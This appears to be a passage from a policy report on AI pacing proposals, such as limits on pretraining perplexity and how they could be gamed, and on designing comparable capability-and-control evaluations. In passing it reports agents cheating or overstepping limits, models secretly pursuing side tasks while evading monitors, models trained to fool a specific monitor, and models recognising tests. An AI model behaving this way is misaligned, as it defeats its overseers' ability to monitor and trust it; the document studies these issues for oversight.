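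OpenAI's longer record supports this. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. On METR's tasks, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

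Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit would miss. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, so a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. The estimate also comes from a period without a limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

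Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero, would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

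Auditors would spot that trick at once, but milder ones could also work. If a company made its model give 1% of the tokens a thousandth of their normal probability, log-perplexity would rise by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07. A model at 0.76 would score 0.83, cancelling more than five months of progress at this year's rate. If the affected tokens were unimportant, such as those that set the layout of comments in code, the model might program as well as before.

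The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. Kaplan calls the evidence for this preliminary and circumstantial, but it fits what AISI and METR found in 2026, when agents cheated or overstepped their limits to reach a goal. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

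Pachocki had already conceded part of this. He named advances outside pretraining as one of four challenges, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the distance from practical tests and the unknown floor. He also wanted limits based on "other measurements" as well as perplexity. Faisal's summary, that the brake "would not work", therefore makes the two companies seem further apart than they are. Kaplan wants to track a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

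### What a limit does to the measure behind it

This problem predates AI and is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that describes something well may stop doing so once consequences depend on it, because people then have a reason to change the number. In Kentucky, for example, scores rose more on the state's own tests, which had consequences, than on the national NAEP test, which had low stakes.

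With AI, a limit would also reverse the direction of the error in reported scores. Companies advertise benchmark scores, so they have a reason to make their models look strong. Under a limit, they would have a reason to make them look weak, and checks designed to catch inflated scores would test for the wrong error.

Loss and capability moved together when pretraining produced most of the gains. If companies shift their effort to reinforcement learning, a model's loss will become a less reliable indicator of what the model can do, even if it is measured honestly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges a similar problem with three measures the company proposed in September, including how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic expects those numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down.

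Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, building up what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Perplexity would stay flat while the limit held, which a reader might mistake for a pause in progress. Once the limit rose, or someone stole the methods, the next models could catch up very quickly.

### Safeguards against gaming

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems, because it would still slow development and companies could amend the standard when they found loopholes. They think other ways of slowing AI would work better, and they support this one only if a reasonable third party judges compliance. That party's auditors would read the training methods and data, and could train a suspicious model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. In the hypothetical case of the suppressed tokens, a short round of ordinary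 training might restore the normal probabilities and reveal the suppression. Some cases would remain unclear, since a company can have honest reasons to change how its models divide text into tokens.

If that third party held a shared test text, the companies would no longer choose the data. Larsen and colleagues think this would be fairly easy to arrange.

Using several measures makes gaming harder if they fail in different ways. If a company used reinforcement learning to get around a perplexity limit, the gain would still show up on a capability index. It also helps to leave at least one measure out of the rule, because nobody then gains by distorting it. NAEP served this purpose for the state tests. If that measure keeps rising while the regulated one stays flat, the limit has probably stopped working.

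The rule can also be worded to make evasion harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss limits on the computing power that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Under the same principle, a perplexity limit would treat any unexplained rise in the score as suspect.

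The proposal relies on auditors with deep access, whose findings may be hard to share. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. But those developers would have to trust the auditor's verdict before they agreed to hold back their own models.

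## How to design a snapshot that can be compared with earlier ones

The AI snapshots that measure control most directly have each appeared only once, while the series with several editions either leave control out or judge it from documents. Here is what the eight main cases measure:

| Snapshot | What it samples | Unit of the result | Interval | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Leading models | Human working time | Irregular | Tasks and method within a version |
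| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models with at least four benchmark scores | Points | Continuous | Two models that set the scale |
| AISI Frontier AI Trends Report | More than 30 leading models | Success rates, hours to break safeguards | One edition so far | Scaffold and token limit for cyber horizons |
| METR Frontier Risk Report | Agents in use at four companies | A verdict in words | One edition so far | Not yet clear |
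| AI Safety Index | Nine companies | Grades from A to F | About half a year | Most indicators |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 13 companies | Indicators satisfied, out of 100 | Roughly a year | Nine of the 100 indicators |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Statements in prose | A year, with shorter updates | The writing process |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | The best systems of November 2024 | Levels 1 to 5 | One edition so far | Descriptions of the levels |

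They also differ in how they treat control, what access they have and where their series break:

| Snapshot | Measure of control | Access | Known breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | None | Public models and some early versions | New tasks in January and November 2026, corrected curves in March |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | Published scores and Epoch's own tests | New statistical model in 2026 |
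| AISI Frontier AI Trends Report | Attacks on safeguards, skills for evading control | Voluntary, from companies | Pause and new test conditions in 2026 |
| METR Frontier Risk Report | Incidents and monitoring | Voluntary, including unreleased models | None yet |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' practices | Public documents and a survey | New company and changed panel in 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about safeguards | Public documents and companies' own reports | 91 new or modified indicators in 2025 |
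| International AI Safety Report | Review of other people's studies | Published research | Several risks dropped in 2026 |
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | None | Published tests and expert judgement | None yet |

Nearly all existing series concentrate on the frontier. Every series with more than one edition has a break in comparability, so a new design should plan for breaks. The series use units that can't be converted into one another, such as transparency points and hours of time horizon. Their timing differs too. METR's risk report assessed four companies over the same four weeks, while the time horizon and Epoch's index add models as results come in.

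### A fixed date and a rule for choosing systems

Suppose a public agency decides to measure AI every April and October. It needs a written rule for choosing systems before it sees any results. AISI chose models for its 2025 report that represented the frontier and were the most likely to end up in high-stakes uses, but two teams could apply that description differently. A stricter rule would be to test these systems as they stand on the first day of the month:

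- the best released model of every developer that was less than a year behind the frontier in the last edition, or that passes a short screening test
- the best unreleased model that each of these developers uses internally
- the three best open-weight models
- the anchor systems from earlier editions

Unreleased models belong in the sample because, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) points out, risks now emerge earlier, during development. But a company may refuse to take part, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI's access as dependent on companies' goodwill. The agency should therefore publish how many companies it asked and how many agreed, and compare only those that took part both times. Suppose the best unreleased model from four companies scores 62 in April and 66 in October.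 If a fifth company joins in October with a model that scores 70, the best score rises by 8 points, although the best score among the original four rose by only 4.

The rule does not include every model a developer offers, because near-copies add little information. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that many entries on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are.

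The agency also has to decide whether to test bare models or finished products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing both, since people encounter AI's risks through applications built on models. Testing bare models in a common scaffold makes capability easier to compare, but testing the product matters more for control, because its filters and monitors are part of what the agency wants to measure.

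### How often to measure

The interval should depend on how fast AI is changing:

growth between editions = 2^(months between editions / doubling time in months)

Here is the growth in time horizon for the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 and for the seven months in METR's first paper:

| Gap | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
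| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

At the faster rate, the horizon grows tenfold between yearly snapshots and about threefold between half-yearly ones. Publication delays add to this. If the agency takes three months to publish, the horizon has already grown by a factor of 1.8 when readers first see the figure. A yearly snapshot with that delay is 15 months old just before the next one comes out, and by then the horizon has grown about 18-fold. With half-yearly snapshots and a one-month delay, it grows about fourfold over the same stage.

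Half-yearly editions published within a month are probably a sensible compromise. Monthly editions would be more current, but deep assessments take too long for that schedule. METR's staff, for example, spent 11 weeks on one question at one company. The calculation applies only to the time horizon, and nobody has a comparable growth rate for control.

### A frozen core beside renewed tasks

The agency could keep 200 core tasks unchanged to track the trend over time, and replace another 100 in each edition to test what the newest systems can do.

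Core tasks need answers that do not go out of date. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by Canada's industry department, ISED) gives "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" as an example of a question whose right answer changes. Tasks that involve websites need saved copies of the pages, which also means testers don't have to give agents live internet access.

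Designers disagree about how long to keep a core. The OECD wants its scales to last until AI matches people in everything, while METR has changed its tasks twice in a year. Designers can estimate how long a core will stay useful. If its longest tasks take people eight times as long as the current best horizon, the best systems will reach them after three doublings, or about 11 months at the faster rate. With a best horizon of one working week, such a core already needs tasks that take people eight working weeks, and timing people on those would be very expensive.

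A core for frontier systems therefore can't last nearly as long as NAEP's. NAEP's investigators recommended using a new question for trends only after two consecutive assessments, but with half-yearly editions that would take a year, and the core might not last that long. The agency should instead run both the new core and the old one on all its systems in the same edition, before the best systems reach the top score on the old one. Recording time and cost would keep a core useful for a little longer.

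### Anchor systems

Anchor systems show whether the test itself has changed. If an unchanged system scores 44% in April and 52% in October, and the difference is too large to be chance, the procedure has become about 8 points easier for systems of that ability.

Open-weight models make good anchors because their developers can't take back copies that others have downloaded. The agency should run these anchors itself and store the software along with the weights. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because some compress it. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The agency should also run each task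 several times, because a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

The other weakness is that open-weight models trail the frontier. On AISI's cyber tests, the lag was 4 to 7 months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best closed model's horizon would be two to four times as long as the best anchor's, so a change that affects only the strongest systems could go unnoticed. Developers could fix this by keeping the previous edition's best closed model available to the agency for one more edition.

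### Two levels of elicitation

Scores are comparable only if every system is tested under the same conditions, but testers who want to find the most a system can do need to adapt the conditions to it. NAAIMES addresses this by separating how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Scoring should always stay the same, while prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do.

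The agency can publish both kinds of score. At the standard level, every system gets the same scaffold, instructions and token limit. At the best-effort level, the testers get ten working days per system, say, and a fixed budget to find whatever works best. An invented example shows how to read the results:

| System and date of test | Standard | Best effort |
|---|---|---|
| April's best system, tested in April | 50% | 58% |
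| April's best system, tested in October | 50% | 64% |
| October's best system, tested in October | 56% | 72% |

The best-effort score rises by 14 points between editions. But April's system gains 6 points when tested with October's tools, so only about 8 points come from the better system. Without the middle row, readers would credit all 14 points to progress in AI.

Testers must not tune their tools on the tasks that produce the published score. NAAIMES calls doing so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments, then using 70–80% of the total for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With 200 tasks, this split would leave about 50 for the result and double its standard error from 3.5 points to 7. NAAIMES adds that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages, so the agency would do better to write separate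 tasks for tuning and keep all 200 for the result.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The error of a score depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the tasks in a test from accuracy on all similar tasks. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 50. Its accuracy on that test is exactly 50%, with no error. A government usually wants to know the model's accuracy on all similar tasks. As an estimate of that, 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, because another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder.

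Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, gives formulas for comparing two models. If each edition uses a fresh set of n tasks, and the best scores are p₁ and p₂, then

standard error of the change = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If a score on 200 tasks rises from 50% to 55% between two snapshots, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points. The rise equals one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

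If both editions use the same tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out. Only the tasks that flip matter, where u is the share that the old system failed and the new one solves, and d is the share that went the other way:

standard error of the change = √[(u + d − (u − d)²) / n]

If 10% of the results change from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. The same rise is then about 1.8 standard errors, which is more convincing but still below the usual threshold of about two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size, the agency would need about 460 tasks if it reused the same ones, or about 1,560 per edition if it replaced them.

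ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A score of 83 out of 100, for example, has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and ISED warns that a model scoring 87 might not really be better. But checking whether two intervals overlap is too cautious when both models took the same tasks. On 200 tasks, scores of 50% and 60% have intervals of about 43–57% and 53–67%, which overlap. But if the higher-scoring model solved 26 tasks that the other failed, and failed 6 that the other solved, the difference is 3.7 standard errors.

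An average can also hide how consistent a system is. Two systems can both score 50% if one solves the same half of the tasks on every attempt and the other solves each task on half of its attempts. A user can learn which jobs to give the first system, but not the second. NIST found a smaller difference in consistency between two sets of puzzles, one about tables and one about logic. A group of models averaged about 83% on both sets but answered individual questions about tables more consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the reliability of AI agents. The agency should publish the share of tasks that a system solves on every attempt beside its average score.

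### Control measured on the same systems

Control needs the same dates and the same systems as capability, and methods that another team can repeat:

| Part of control | Test | What to keep for the next edition |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Count forbidden actions in 3,000 isolated runs | Tasks and instructions for reviewers |
| Safeguards | Time several teams of attackers who have never worked on the system | The complete product, for new teams to attack |
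| Oversight | Give the system a secret side task and see whether a monitor notices | The monitor |

The oversight test follows experiments that METR ran in 2025, in which a model worked on one software task while secretly carrying out another. METR found that models with longer time horizons were better at both evading monitors and serving as monitors. The agency should therefore use April's monitor again in October, alongside the best new one. If April's monitor catches 80% of side tasks in April and 60% in October, but the new one catches 80% in October, models have become better at hiding their work and monitors have kept up. The agency would have to keep the monitor secret, since METR also found that a small model trained against a specific monitor can learn to fool it.

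Rare behaviour remains hard to measure. If 3,000 runs contain no forbidden action, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so NAAIMES says evaluators should report any sign of this with the results. It cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Official guidance covers capability much better than control. The NAAIMES document leaves out tests of safeguards and propensity, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will address agents next. On 24 November NIST published a draft on uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do, and invited comments until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). For now, an agency that wants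 comparable measures of control has to set much of the standard itself.

### Numbered versions and published corrections

NAAIMES recommends version numbers with three parts, which show how serious a change is. The agency could attach a rule to each part:

| Change | Example | New version | What happens to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Agents lose internet access | 2.0.0 | It continues only after a bridge study |
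| Addition | New tasks outside the core | 2.1.0 | The core trend continues |
| Repair | A faulty scoring program | 2.1.1 | The agency recalculates old results and publishes both values |

By this rule, AISI's recent changes would be a redesign. On 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most evaluations after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. METR's corrected curves of March 2026 would be a repair. Even a repair can change published horizons, so anyone who quotes a horizon needs to give the version.

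The agency should run the bridge study in the edition where the method changes, while the old systems are still available. If the old conditions are no longer safe, the agency should start a new trend and label it as new.

The agency should also write its analysis plan and draft its results page before it receives the models, so that testers can't switch to whichever measure shows the most dramatic change. NAAIMES endorses this practice, known as preregistration. It also recommends that testers keep the full logs, the exact version of the model and the name of the company that hosted it, so that others can check the results.

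### Secret tasks and an outside audit

Publishing the tasks lets others check them, but developers may then train on them. ISED favours openness by default, with three levels of detail. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more, and developers get the weaknesses found in their own systems. ISED also suggests keeping part of each test secret to detect leaks. If a system scores 80% on 100 published tasks and 65% on 100 secret ones from the same pool, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and leakage is a likely explanation.

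Evaluators have not settled what proportion of test tasks to keep unpublished. ISED thinks it has to be large, because developers can use published tasks to generate similar ones for training. In the United States, NIST has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the programme covers selected areas.

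Testing a closed model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer, so they can't be kept fully secret. The agency could require developers to delete the records, and could use some tasks only on models that it runs on its own computers.

Secrecy also means the public has to trust the agency, so an outside auditor should receive the tasks, logs and scoring programs and re-score a random sample. When each edition begins, the agency can also publish a cryptographic hash of the core (a short code that changes if anyone alters a task). The auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the core stayed the same without revealing it. AEF-1, a standard that METR staff contributed to, covers independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations such as this one.

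### One number or many

A single score is easy to remember and graph, but it can hide worse results on some benchmarks behind better results on others. Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found evidence of one general ability, which makes an overall score meaningful, along with separate abilities for individual benchmarks. They also found that as models grow, their results can improve on one benchmark and get worse on another.

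A model's score also depends on the theory of capability behind the evaluation. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) point out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores if the method gives some questions more weight. They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators record and justify such assumptions. The agency should also give researchers the results for every task, even if the tasks stay secret, so that researchers can recalculate the scores another way.

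The best compromise seems to be to report one capability score for each subject and one result for each part of control. Capability and control should never go into the same total. If capability rose by 10 points and control fell by 10, the total would stay the same although the risk had probably increased.

### A specimen page for a politician

The page for politicians should start from a decision. AISI's summary of the network's work includes advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, to establish first what decision an evaluation will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose limitations and conflicts of interest. Here is an invented page that follows this advice:

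| AI snapshot, October edition | Version 2.1.0 |
|---|---|
| Date | These results describe AI systems on 1 October. The agency published them on 1 November and will measure again on 1 April. |
| Decision | Should companies have to submit unreleased AI systems for testing? |
| Finding on capability | The best released system completed 68% of 200 software tasks, up from 50% for the best one in April. The best unreleased system completed 80%. |
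| Finding on control | The best released system took forbidden actions in 12 of 3,000 runs. April's best system did so in 15. |
| Uncertainty | The rise since April is probably between 11 and 25 points, and the unreleased system's lead is probably between 6 and 18. The change in forbidden actions could easily be chance. |
| Check on the test | Older systems scored about the same as in April, so the test does not seem to have become easier. |
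| Not tested | Two of eight companies refused access to their unreleased systems. The agency did not test biology, languages other than English, or work that only a person can judge. All runs took place on a closed network, and systems may behave differently in ordinary use. |
| Funding | The government paid for the tests. AI companies gave access but no money. |
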